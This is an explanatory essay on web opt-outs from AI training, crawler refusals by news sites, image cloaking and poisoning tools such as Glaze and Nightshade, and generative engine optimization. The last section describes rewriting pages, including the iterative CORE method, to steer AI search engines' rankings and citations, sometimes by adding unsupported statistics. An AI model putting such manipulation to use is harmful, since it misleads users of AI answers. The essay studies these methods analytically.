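The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. The group also struggled to agree on purposes, and minutes from the IETF (2026) record that by March it had removed many of the contentious terms from its vocabulary. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the August 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), keeps two categories: training a model that generates content, and search that links to the original page and shows only excerpts from it. It has no category for an assistant that reads a page and summarises it in an answer, so an owner who objects to this would have no standard way to say so.

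The companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), adds a line to robots.txt that works much like a Content Signal. A site owner could refuse AI training across a whole site with `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` but permit it for a single folder. In late November 2026, it was still a working-group draft, and according to a note on the vocabulary, the vocabulary's contents do not reflect consensus. Neither draft would oblige anyone to follow a preference, which Keller and Thomson leave to law and contracts.

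The drafts also disadvantage site owners by applying a preference only to copies that crawlers fetch while it is in force. If the nurse changes her file today, the change does not cover copies that crawlers made last year, and the Common Crawl archive has copies going back to 2008.

### Whose decision an opt-out is

To test whether opt-outs are protests by individual site owners, Lawenda crawled lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains in October 2026 and reached 3,445,751 sites. The share that published an opt-out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. He then compared each opt-out file with the templates of companies that build or host websites, and looked for identical files on different sites.

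Platform and hosting provider defaults produced 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. Lawenda calls this delegated consent, in which an intermediary sets a signal on behalf of its users. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, accounts for most of the Czech and Slovak cases. Its default settings permit search and refuse AI training. In archived copies of 25 sampled shops, 23 gained the opt-out line between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Shoptet probably added it for all of them, since so many shopkeepers are unlikely to have made the same decision within a few weeks. Without Shoptet's default, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

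Opt-out rates also depend heavily on a platform's default setting. When a platform opts sites out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carry an opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to switch it on. Some owners who keep the default may have seen it and agreed with it, but the opt-out alone doesn't show whether an owner did so or never opened the settings page.

This makes opt-out counts weaker evidence of how the public feels about AI. A rise in the Czech Republic may come from one company's update, which affects mostly product descriptions. Files that someone wrote for a single site are better evidence of a decision. After Lawenda removed trivial differences between files, only 0.23% to 0.44% of reachable sites had such an individual opt-out, and software had probably generated some of these too. Other owners chose to opt out by switching on an option or copying a list of crawlers,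 so the number of deliberate refusals could be higher.

The absence of an opt-out is just as hard to interpret. Some owners may want AI systems to find their sites, since some sites explicitly invite AI search crawlers, but others may never have considered the question. Site owners also often don't own the rights to the content on their sites. A forum's operator can refuse crawlers on behalf of thousands of people who wrote the posts, or leave the forum open without asking any of them.

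Lawenda's own lists have a gap, because he took the domains from Common Crawl. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that refuses its crawler rarely enters the archive and is then missing from any list made from it. To measure the effect, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the full Slovak registry and reached 7,787 of them. The 2,010 that were on the Common Crawl list opted out at a rate of 2.94%, and the other 5,777 at 4.78%. Together this gives

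$$\frac{2010 \times 2.94\% + 5777 \times 4.78\%}{7787} \approx 4.3\%.$$

The list therefore missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that refused Common Crawl's crawler by name.

The missing sites also change the estimate of who decides to refuse crawlers. In the random sample, vendor defaults set 30% of the opt-outs, compared with 71% on the Slovak list, and files for individual sites made up 47%. Shoptet's default allows Common Crawl's crawler, so its shops stay on the list, while owners who wrote their own rules refusing many crawlers tended to drop off it. The range of 15% to 78% therefore probably overstates the role of platforms, but vendor defaults still account for nearly a third of the opt-outs in the one country with a representative sample.

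### Who withdraws

Refusal can distort training data because popular sites refuse far more often than others. In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a widely used popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* reports that a quarter of the thousand most visited websites refused GPTBot in 2025, compared with about a tenth of the top million.

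Reliable news sites are also more likely to refuse AI crawlers than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, all listed by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation whose reviewers rate news outlets for accuracy and political bias. The study fetched the sites' robots.txt files from seven parts of the world and searched them for the names of 63 AI crawlers and assistants. Of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% refused at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

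Copies in the Internet Archive show how the gap between reputable and misinformation sites opened. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites refused an AI crawler. The share reached 50% four months later and nearly 60% by May 2025, so most of the increase came in those first four months. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period. Reputable publishers also seem to follow news about crawlers closely. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 of them changed their robots.txt files from partly allowing its crawler to refusing it entirely.

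Popularity could explain some of the gap in refusal rates, because reputable news sites tend to have more visitors and larger technical staffs. The researchers compared the popularity of the 1,908 reputable and 45 misinformation sites that refused a crawler. Similar shares of both groups ranked among the top 10,000 or so websites, but the groups diverged below that, and the researchers conclude that popularity alone does not account for the gap. This is a fairly weak test because it doesn't compare the refusal rates of equally popular sites. A more helpful test is their manual check of 14 misinformation sites in the top 10,000, ten of which placed no restrictions on AI crawlers. The other four make up 29%, about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general but half the rate for reputable ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that popularity explains part of the gap and something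 else explains the rest.

The researchers also requested every site's homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers to see whether the server would refuse. About a quarter of each group blocked ClaudeBot (24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites). Under the older name Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Misinformation sites are thus much less likely to disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt, but not always less likely to block them. Perhaps their hosting companies block unfamiliar programs by default, much as platforms write opt-outs for their users. A developer that obeys robots.txt faces both kinds of refusal, so it still loses many more reputable sites than misinformation sites.

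In May 2025, about 53% of reputable sites and 5% of misinformation sites refused GPTBot in robots.txt. If a crawler that obeyed robots.txt started with 100 of each, it would be left with 47 reputable and 95 misinformation sites, and the share of misinformation sites would rise from half to about two thirds. This is the same selection effect as in the bypass example, though on the real web the starting proportions are different and sites vary greatly in how much text they publish.

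Refusals may already have changed training data. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb. The share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from hyperpartisan sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. These percentages probably do not all refer to the same total, because hyperpartisan outlets can hardly supply 40% of a general web dataset. The changes are consistent with the pattern of refusals, but the comparison does not show how much of the change refusals caused, because outlets also open, close and change how much they publish over five years.

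### What a model loses

Opt-outs removed less text than the percentages for news sites might suggest. When Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages, 8% of the tokens disappeared. News, science and health sites lost the most. To find out what this does to a model, they defined the data compliance gap as the difference in test scores between a model trained on everything and one trained only on what the opt-outs leave:

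$$\text{gap} = \text{score}_{\text{all data}} - \text{score}_{\text{compliant data}}.$$

The researchers trained models of 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the data. Average scores across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning were about the same, at 42.5% for the model trained on everything and 42.8% for the one trained without sites that refuse AI crawlers. When the researchers removed another 1,158 news publishers to imitate a future in which all news sites refuse, the average was 42.6%.

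Models this small do so poorly on some of the tests that any gap between them would be hard to see. On CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would score 20%, the two models scored 20.8% and 20.2%. The result is more convincing for tests on which the models clearly beat guessing, such as easy science questions, where they scored 70.0% and 69.1%.

Differences did appear in narrower fields. The compliant model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to mislead a model. In a second set of experiments, Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the pages that certain kinds of sites had withheld. Adding the medical pages raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a broader set of health and science questions from 44.5% to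 46.9%. Adding the withheld news, or the mathematics and science pages, did not consistently help. The medical gains are small and come from single training runs, but they make sense because a few large publishers hold much of the specialised medical text and nobody else writes it.

Some news text stayed in the data after opt-outs because other websites had republished the articles or quoted them at length, and an opt-out doesn't cover copies on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched for runs of 50 words or word pieces that also appeared in New York Times articles. They found matches in 0.354% of the original documents and in 0.267% after removing the sites that had opted out. The model trained without those sites reproduced less of the newspaper's wording and answered slightly fewer questions about its articles, 27.5% compared with 28.9%.

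A larger example is Apertus, a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Its developers applied opt-outs retroactively. If a site had refused AI crawlers by the time they prepared the data, they also removed pages collected years earlier, when the site was still open. This goes further than the IETF drafts would require. Apertus shows that a developer can build a large general-purpose model under this rule, but not how the rule affected the model's performance, because the developers did not release a version trained on the full data for comparison.

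Fan and colleagues tested the models' knowledge, not their values, and the reason the models did so well may not apply to values. A model can learn who won an election from one surviving copy of a report. But to learn how many people share an opinion, or how they usually argue for it, a model needs roughly the right mixture of sources, which copies of a few articles do not restore. Fan and colleagues found that the overall mixture of topics and formats changed little, apart from less news and science and more personal blogs. That is somewhat reassuring, but they did not test whether the compliant model had different moral or political views, which could shift without changing any of the test scores.

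### Licences and filters

Text from a site that refuses AI crawlers can still reach some models. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* lists newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and Bild, that admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse others, which the study attributes to licensing agreements. OpenAI may therefore have more reliable news than the contents of Common Crawl suggest. Developers without such agreements, including universities and most open projects, have to use what remains. Licensing also favours sellers large enough to negotiate. Nobody is likely to license the nurse's blog, or to trace and pay the former members of a forum that has closed itself to crawlers.

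Quality filters may make up for some of the rest. The same study scored samples of FineWeb with the classifier that selects pages for FineWeb-Edu. As restrictions spread, the share of text that passed rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. A developer can also filter out known misinformation sites, which would remove much of the imbalance between reliable and unreliable news. But filters can only choose among the pages that are left, so if moderate outlets have withdrawn, a filter can give partisan ones less weight but can't supply the missing reports. A filter that scores only form may also pass well-written falsehoods.

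Opt-outs, licences and filters apply to websites, and the owner or the developer decides on them. An illustrator who posts her work on a social media platform cannot edit the platform's robots.txt file or negotiate its licences. But she controls the pictures she uploads, and some artists have started to alter theirs before posting.

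## Do image cloaking and similar tools protect the people who use them?

Image cloaking makes small changes to a picture, hard for people to see, to mislead a model that trains on it. The best-known cloaking tool is Glaze, a free program from computer scientists at the University of Chicago. Professional artists worried about style mimicry contacted them in September 2022, soon after Stable Diffusion's public release. A mimic downloads perhaps 20 of an artist's pictures and gives an existing image generator a little extra training on them, called fine-tuning, so that it can produce new pictures in her style. Fine-tuning took less than 20 minutes on an inexpensive graphics card.

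Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 1,000 artists for their paper *Glaze*. Over 95% of the artists posted their work online. Of these, 53% had already started posting less or taken work down, or expected to. The Glaze tool was meant to let artists keep posting pictures by making them useless to anyone trying to mimic their style.

### How Glaze changes a picture

Suppose an illustrator paints in soft watercolours. Glaze first picks a target style at random from styles that are moderately different from hers, such as Van Gogh's oil painting. If the target were too similar, imitations would still look like her work. An image generator then repaints her picture in the target style, keeping the subject and layout. Glaze uses this second picture only as a guide.

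Image generators don't learn directly from pixels. A component called a feature extractor turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content and style, and the generator learns from those. Glaze looks for a small change to the original picture that makes its numbers resemble those of the repainted one:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_x| < p.$$

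Here $x$ is the original picture, $\delta_x$ is the change to its pixels (the cloak), and $x+\delta_x$ is the picture the illustrator posts. $T$ is the target style, $\Omega(x,T)$ is the repainted picture, and $\Phi$ is the feature extractor. $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures how far apart two lists of numbers are. $|\delta_x|$ approximates how different the original and cloaked pictures look to people, and $p$ is its limit, which was 0.05 in the main tests.

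Glaze solves this in 500 small steps, adjusting the pixels to reduce the distance and adding a penalty whenever the visible change exceeds the limit. The two pictures differ almost only in style, so Glaze uses nearly all of the permitted change on style. People still see a watercolour, but a generator fine-tuned on many such pictures learns to associate the illustrator's name with something closer to Van Gogh.

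Glaze computes the cloak with one particular feature extractor, $\Phi$. This is a weakness because, if a mimic's generator uses a different extractor, the cloak may barely change that extractor's output.

### How Nightshade differs

Glaze protects one artist's style from someone who fine-tunes a generator on her work. Nightshade, a later tool from the same laboratory, targets developers who train general image generators on pictures from the whole web, and tries to corrupt what a model learns about a subject. It alters pictures in a similar way to Glaze, but uses a picture of a different subject as the guide. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but the features a model extracts from it move towards those of a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures produces something cat-like when asked for a dog. The damage can also spread to related words such as "puppy" and "wolf".

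*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reported that about 100 altered pictures could be enough to corrupt how an image generator depicts one subject. So few could affect a model trained on hundreds of millions of images because they compete only with other pictures of the same subject. In the 600-million-image dataset the researchers examined, most subjects appeared in fewer than 240,000 images (0.04%).

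Glaze is meant to help an artist who cloaks her pictures even if nobody else uses it, while Nightshade works only if many people alter pictures of the same subject. If one artist alters a few pictures of dogs with Nightshade, it has almost no effect.

### From the first tests to LightShed

The original tests of Glaze were encouraging. Shan and colleagues fine-tuned generators on cloaked and uncloaked pictures and asked artists to compare the imitations with an artist's real work. For current artists, raters judged the protection successful in 94.3% of cases with Glaze and 4.6% without it. When an artist cloaked only a quarter of her pictures, the rate was still 87.2%. The raters came from artists' own networks and most wanted to use the tool, so they may have judged it generously.

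A year later, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. They showed paid online workers pairs of imitations, one from a generator fine-tuned on cloaked pictures and the other from one fine-tuned on the originals. The workers judged which image looked better and, separately, which better matched the artist's style. The mimicry's success rate was the share of votes for the imitation made from cloaked pictures. A rate of 50% means the cloak makes no difference, and a rate near 0% means it protects the artist almost completely.

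Imitations made from pictures cloaked with Glaze won 30% of the votes even when the researchers made no attempt to get around the cloaking, whereas tests by Glaze's makers implied at most 10%. The researchers had only used a common fine-tuning program that differed slightly from the one in the original tests. When they first treated the pictures with widely available image tools, the median share rose above 40% for all three protections, or more than 20 of the 50 votes cast on each question for each artist. The protections worked about as poorly for famous historical artists, whose work generators have already trained on, as for little-known contemporary ones.

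The online workers may have missed differences that a trained artist would notice. Hönig and colleagues wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' weaknesses. The workers' judgments are still relevant, because many of an illustrator's customers are not artists either.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that software can also find the altered pictures automatically. The tool detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on unaltered pictures in the test. It also removed the changes, which made the pictures usable for training again. It worked on Glaze and several other tools too, because anyone can download these tools and study the patterns they leave.

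*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) helps explain why detection works so well. The changes these tools make look like faint noise to a person, but they follow the lines and shapes of the picture in a regular way that software can recognise. Applying Glaze and Nightshade one after the other made the pattern easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for extra safety may be making it easier for software to pick out her pictures.

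### Results from 2026

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether image protections still work when someone uses a different AI model from the one the protection was designed against. They studied six protections, including Mist but not Glaze. Most of the six try to stop people from editing a photograph with AI. In 2,100 editing tasks, protective changes computed against one model often had little effect on a model of a different kind. Processing a picture with such a model could also remove the protection, after which any program could edit the picture. Removing it this way reduced the gap between the edited images and what they should look like by 50 to 70% on a standard measure. Zhao and colleagues point out that this can happen without hostile intent, since someone may just use an ordinary editing program built on another model.

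*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* by Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) reports slightly better results from tests of six protections on 300 artworks, again without Glaze or Nightshade. They counted an artwork as protected if its score reached the level at which raters had judged about half of the imitations to be unrecognisable in style or too distorted to use. After a strong removal method, the best single protection at its highest setting still protected between 47% and 55% of the artworks, depending on the measure. This protection is modest, because up to half of the imitations of a protected artwork may still succeed.

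The same protection worked much better for some artworks than for others. Even when no one tried to remove it, using one setting for every artwork left about 18% of them under-protected on one measure of style, and 48% of the hardest-to-protect quarter. An artist who knows only a tool's average success rate therefore can't tell whether her own pictures are safe. Kang and colleagues built a program that predicts, before she posts a picture, whether it will be protected. When they applied the strong removal method, only 33% of the artworks the program had warned about stayed protected, against 74% of the others. A warning like this may be more useful than a stronger cloak, because the artist can still decide not to post the picture.

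### Why a posted picture falls behind

An illustrator has to choose a cloak before she knows what a mimic will do, and she can't change it on copies people have already downloaded. If she posted a cloaked watercolour in 2023, a mimic who saved it could try a removal method from 2026. She can cloak the picture again and replace it on her own website, but the old version may survive in a dataset, an archive or a stranger's folder.

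Mimics can also try again when a method fails. In the study by Hönig and colleagues, a mimic who tried four methods and kept the best result for each image did better than one who had the original pictures but made only one attempt. The makers of Glaze responded with version 2.1, which resists the specific methods in the study. The update helped with pictures that artists cloaked afterwards, but not with those already online.

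Cloaking that fails can leave an artist worse off than no protection, because she may trust the tool and post a picture she would otherwise have kept offline. If many artists in the Glaze survey did this, cloaking may have increased the amount of art available for training, although no study has measured this effect.

### Whether the tools deter developers

The makers of Nightshade, who do not claim it is unbreakable, told MediaNama (2024) that they wanted to raise the cost of training on unlicensed images until paying artists became a realistic alternative. They also argued that developers can ignore opt-out signals without consequences. Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, told The Markup (2023) that artists have so little power that "anything will just help tremendously".

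According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* puts the figure at over 8.8 million. These numbers do not measure how many altered pictures exist. They include repeat downloads and downloads by people who never used the programs. They also combine Nightshade with Glaze, which does not try to corrupt what a model learns about a subject.

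A rough estimate shows how many altered pictures it would take to affect a developer. In one of their tests, Shan and colleagues needed altered pictures equal to about 2% of a subject's clean ones. Let $C$ be the number of clean pictures of a subject in the training data, $k$ the number of altered ones, and $d$ the share of altered pictures that a filter catches. To corrupt the subject, enough pictures must get past the filter:

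$$k(1-d) \geq 0.02\,C.$$

For a fairly common subject with 240,000 clean pictures, this gives:

| Share of altered pictures the filter catches | Altered pictures needed | Altered pictures per 100 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no filter) | 4,800 | 2 |
| 90% | 48,000 | 20 |
| 99% | 480,000 | 200 |
| 99.98% | 24 million | 10,000 |

Without a filter, users of a tool with millions of downloads could realistically produce 4,800 altered pictures, provided that they choose the same subject and push it towards the same wrong subject. Against a filter as good as LightShed was in the laboratory, they would have to produce more than two altered pictures of that subject per download, and the altered pictures would then outnumber the clean ones by a hundred to one.

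The outcome depends mostly on whether developers filter, and how well their filters detect pictures altered by new versions of the tools. A detector trained on this year's version of Nightshade might miss more pictures altered by next year's, and updating it would cost money, as Nightshade's makers intend. But a developer can run one detector over millions of pictures automatically, whereas licensing requires negotiating with and paying each artist or agency. Artists also have to wait for the tools to run. Glaze originally took about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary computer processor, so a portfolio of 200 pictures would have taken about 24 hours.

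If a developer detects a picture altered with Nightshade and throws it out, the artist gets what she wanted, and Nightshade has worked as an opt-out signal that the developer has a selfish reason to respect. The tool achieves nothing for her if the developer removes the changes and trains on the picture. Throwing out these pictures would also leave artists who object to AI underrepresented in the training data.

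None of these studies reports that Glaze or Nightshade has damaged an image generator that a company trained on pictures from the web. The closest evidence is a controlled test of fine-tuning, in which the Glaze researchers used a commercial style-mimicry service and found that their cloaks still worked. Developers may be filtering out the altered pictures, there may be too few to cause damage, or a company may have noticed damage and repaired it without telling anyone. No measured effect therefore supports the claim that the tools push developers towards licensing.

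LightShed's makers have released it only for research and say they warned the cloaking tools' developers about the weaknesses. One of them, Phillip Rieger, told Fast Company Middle East that people should not trust the tools blindly. Cloaking may still deter a careless mimic, but illustrators should not post cloaked work that they would be unwilling to post uncloaked.

### Fonts that garble copied text

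Writers have fewer options than illustrators, because a small change to a word is much easier to notice than a small change to a pixel. Some new tools separate the text that people see from the text stored in the file. RMIT University in Melbourne launched one of them, Sans AI, in December 2026 with the Australian Writers' Guild and the Melbourne office of the advertising agency TBWA (Bledsoe, 2026, *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI*). The tool replaces every character in a PDF with a random code that only that document's font can draw correctly. The page looks normal, but a program that extracts the text gets nothing useful.

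The tool also has a mode for social media, where users cannot choose a font. MacWright's *Sans AI* (2026) examined a sample in which the tool had reversed groups of letters, replaced some letters with lookalikes from another alphabet and inserted invisible characters. Hidden instructions make the browser display the letters in the right order. MacWright says the mode for web pages doesn't use a font either, but The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), a blog post by a screen-reader user, describes text published with a special web font.

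A screen reader uses a page's stored text to read the page aloud to someone who can't see it. The Inclusive Lens tried to read a one-page sample PDF with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. Two programs reported that the document was empty, and a third produced no words. VoiceOver's image recognition gave a three-sentence summary that changed with each scan. Claude also got nothing from the stored text, but it read all nine paragraphs within seconds by looking at the page as an image.

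In that test, the tool kept a blind person from reading the text but did not stop an AI system. That is a fair objection to using such fonts on any public page, but it does not show that they fail against training. A crawler that collects billions of pages usually saves the stored text and does not process each page as an image, which would cost much more. The garbled text would then probably fail the developer's language and quality filters and be left out of the training data. The fonts are likely to work less well against an assistant that reads one page to answer a question, because processing a single page as an image is more practical.

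The makers of ShieldFont, a similar tool from August 2026, are more careful about what they promise. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* reports that they do not claim their text damages models or gets past quality filters. They want to make scraping too expensive to be worth it, and they acknowledge that a determined collector can recover the words. They told Creative Bloq, "We're simply against the idea that publishing is the same as consenting."

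Sighted readers also can't search a garbled page for a word, copy a sentence from it or run it through a translation program that needs the stored text, and they may never find it through a search engine. Cloaked pictures cause fewer of these problems. A captioning program described Glaze pictures correctly in the original study, so a blind user who relies on automatic descriptions would probably still get a useful one. The main drawback for viewers is the visible change to the picture, though about 92% of the artists surveyed found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art.

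### Traps for crawlers

Site owners can also trap crawlers in generated pages. Nepenthes, released by an anonymous developer in January 2025, creates an endless maze of pages that link only to more generated pages. It sends them slowly and can fill them with random text, so a crawler that ignores robots.txt collects nonsense instead of the real site. Two months later, Cloudflare introduced a milder tool called AI Labyrinth, which uses hidden links on customers' pages to lead suspicious crawlers to AI-written pages. Those pages contain real scientific facts because Cloudflare did not want to add false information to the web.

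A trap can affect a model only if its pages get past the developer's filters, and random text is one of the easier things to filter out. The trap is more likely to waste the crawler operator's time and money, although the site also uses some of its own computing power to generate the pages. Human readers should never see these pages, but a screen reader can still read aloud a link that is hidden only from sight, so the site owner has to hide it from that software as well.

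A trap that catches search crawlers can also make a site harder for readers to find. The documentation for Nepenthes, one such trap, warns that a site using it will probably disappear from search results. An owner who is angry about AI training may accept that, but a hotel or a shop needs customers to find it through search. Many businesses are now also trying to get AI systems to read more of their pages.

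## What happens to writing aimed at AI search engines?

Businesses want AI systems to read their pages because many people now get an answer without opening a website. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. According to Chowdhury, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google result pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because they may appear more often for questions that need no further reading. Still, a hotel owner seeing these figures may decide that a mention in the answer matters more than a high place among the links below it. An industry of consultants now sells generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or rewriting pages so that AI search engines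 mention or cite them.

### From a question to a citation

Suppose a traveller asks ChatGPT for a quiet hotel near a railway station. The model turns the question into several search queries, and a search system returns a ranked list of pages. The model reads text from these pages, writes an answer and links to some of them. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed these steps by sending 651 questions about American home internet services to a small ChatGPT model through OpenAI's interface for programmers. The model wrote about four queries per question, retrieved 26 pages on average and cited three. Every page it cited came from its search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20.

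The hotel owner can try to get her page into the search results, for example by giving it a title close to what travellers ask. She can also rewrite the text so that a model already reading the page uses more of it. Or she can persuade other websites to praise the hotel, since the model may recommend it after reading a travel blog, without opening the hotel's own page. The first research on GEO tested only changes to text that a model was already reading.

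### Measuring visibility in an answer

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the practice its name and a way to measure success. In a list of links, a page's place is a good enough measure. In an AI answer, one source may support a single sentence and another most of the text, so the researchers counted words and gave more weight to early sentences, which people are more likely to read. The visibility of source $i$ is

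$$V_i = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_i} |s|\, e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/N}}{\sum_{s} |s|}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of sentences that cite the source, $|s|$ is the number of words in a sentence, $\mathrm{pos}(s)$ is its place in the answer and $N$ is the number of sentences. The denominator sums over the whole answer. When a sentence cites two sources, each gets half its words. The researchers then scaled the results so that they add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer.

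Say that the traveller gets three sentences, based on the hotel's page and a travel guide:

| Sentence | Words | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Hotel | 0.72 |
| 2 | 20 | Guide | 0.51 |
| 3 | 10 | Both | 0.37 |

The hotel gets 10 × 0.72 + 5 × 0.37, or about 9.0, and the guide gets 20 × 0.51 + 5 × 0.37, or about 12.1. After scaling, the hotel has 43% of the visibility and the guide 57%. If the first two sentences changed places, the hotel's share would fall to 30%, even though its word count would be the same. But its share would stay at 43% if the first sentence were a warning about train noise, because the formula does not measure how a source is described.

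Aggarwal and colleagues took 1,000 test questions and the top five Google results for each. A language model rewrote one of the five pages, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered the question using all five. Without rewriting, the chosen page had an average visibility of 19.3%, close to the expected one-fifth. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, and making the text more fluent to 24.7%. Repeating words from the question, an old way to rank higher in ordinary search engines, lowered it to 17.7%. The paper's well-known claim of "up to 40%" comes from the result for quotations, which is 41% higher than the visibility without rewriting.

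Rewriting text to make it more visible can easily introduce unsupported claims. In one example, the model added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an essay about robots and work without giving a source, and the essay's visibility rose by 65.5%.

### Later tests, and what happens when everyone does it

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents. The AI system recommended products in three areas (retail goods, video games and books) and answered questions in three others (general web questions, news and debates). The researchers tried nine methods, including most of those from the earlier paper and a new one that puts a summary for AI readers at the top of the page. They measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations.

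Only three of the 54 combinations of method and area produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest improvement was 0.36 places, from adding the summary to retail pages. By contrast, putting a retail page first in the material the model read moved the page's citation up by 2.77 places. Adding statistics, one of the best methods in the earlier paper, moved debate pages down by 0.80 places.

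Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the use of different measures. A page can supply more of an answer's words without being cited earlier, so both results can be right. Being cited earlier probably matters more for a hotel in a list of recommendations, and the evidence that simple rewriting achieves this is weak.

They also let more and more of the competing pages use the same method. The average gain per page shrank steadily and approached zero when every page used it. A small example shows why. Suppose that four equally good hotels compete for space in an answer. Hotel $i$ has an appeal to the model of $a_i$, and its share of the answer is

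$$\frac{a_i}{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4}.$$

Each hotel starts with an appeal of 1, and rewriting its page doubles this to 2.

| Hotels that rewrite | Share of each hotel that rewrites | Share of each hotel that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 29% | 14% |
| 4 | 25% | – |

The first hotel to rewrite its page gains a lot. Once all four have done it, each is back to a 25% share and has paid a consultant. If one hotel then restored its old page, its share would drop to 14%, so none can safely go back. The traveller benefits if the hotels compete by describing their rooms more clearly, but loses if they compete by making up statistics.

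The gains cancel for every hotel only because the hotels start equal and the method helps each of them equally. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth became 115.1% more visible and the top page became 30.3% less visible. This may be an opportunity for small websites, as they suggest, but a page that starts with very little visibility can double it and still have little.

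If common methods stop working, an author can look for one that her competitors have neglected. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the American bank Capital One, automated this search in *Beyond the Vacuum*. They defined 15 ways to rewrite a page, which gives 32,768 possible combinations. For each of thousands of questions, they searched for combinations that raised the page's visibility, then trained a small language model to choose one based on all the competing pages. When no competitor had rewritten anything, the method raised a page's visibility from 20.0% to 32.6%, compared with 28.0% for the best earlier method. As the share of rewritten pages rose from none to 80%, the visibility it achieved fell by 11.4%, less than with any other method tested. Pages that were not rewritten lost visibility as their competitors rewrote theirs.

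The competitors in these tests used simpler methods. If they all used the new one, the arithmetic of the four hotels would apply again. The method also changed what the pages claimed. Their score on an automatic rating of faithfulness to the original text fell from 8.29 to 4.90. Sourirajan and colleagues point out that the rating does not distinguish invented claims from correct additions. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but a hotel owner who publishes the new text without checking it won't know which of the added claims are true.

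### Tests on live websites

In the experiments so far, researchers gave the model a fixed set of texts. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, put products from 80 fictional brands on a public website. Each brand had six versions of the same product, which differed only in their descriptions, their reviews and, very slightly, their prices. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the pages and rank the six versions.

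One method, CORE, did far better than the others. It adds text to a page, checks how a model ranks the page, and revises the text until the rank improves. Pages with CORE's text ranked first for 66.3% to 76.3% of the brands, depending on the AI system, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The effect was much larger than Puerto and colleagues found, probably because CORE adjusts its text to actual rankings and because nothing else distinguished the products.

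CORE's success also depended on the AI system and the order of the links. When Claude read the same texts, it usually ranked CORE's version last. With ChatGPT, reversing the order of the links raised CORE's success rate from 73.8% to 93.8%. Kong and colleagues had also used ChatGPT's rankings to tune some of the texts. They gave all three systems the addresses of the pages, so the experiment did not test whether a search would have found those pages.

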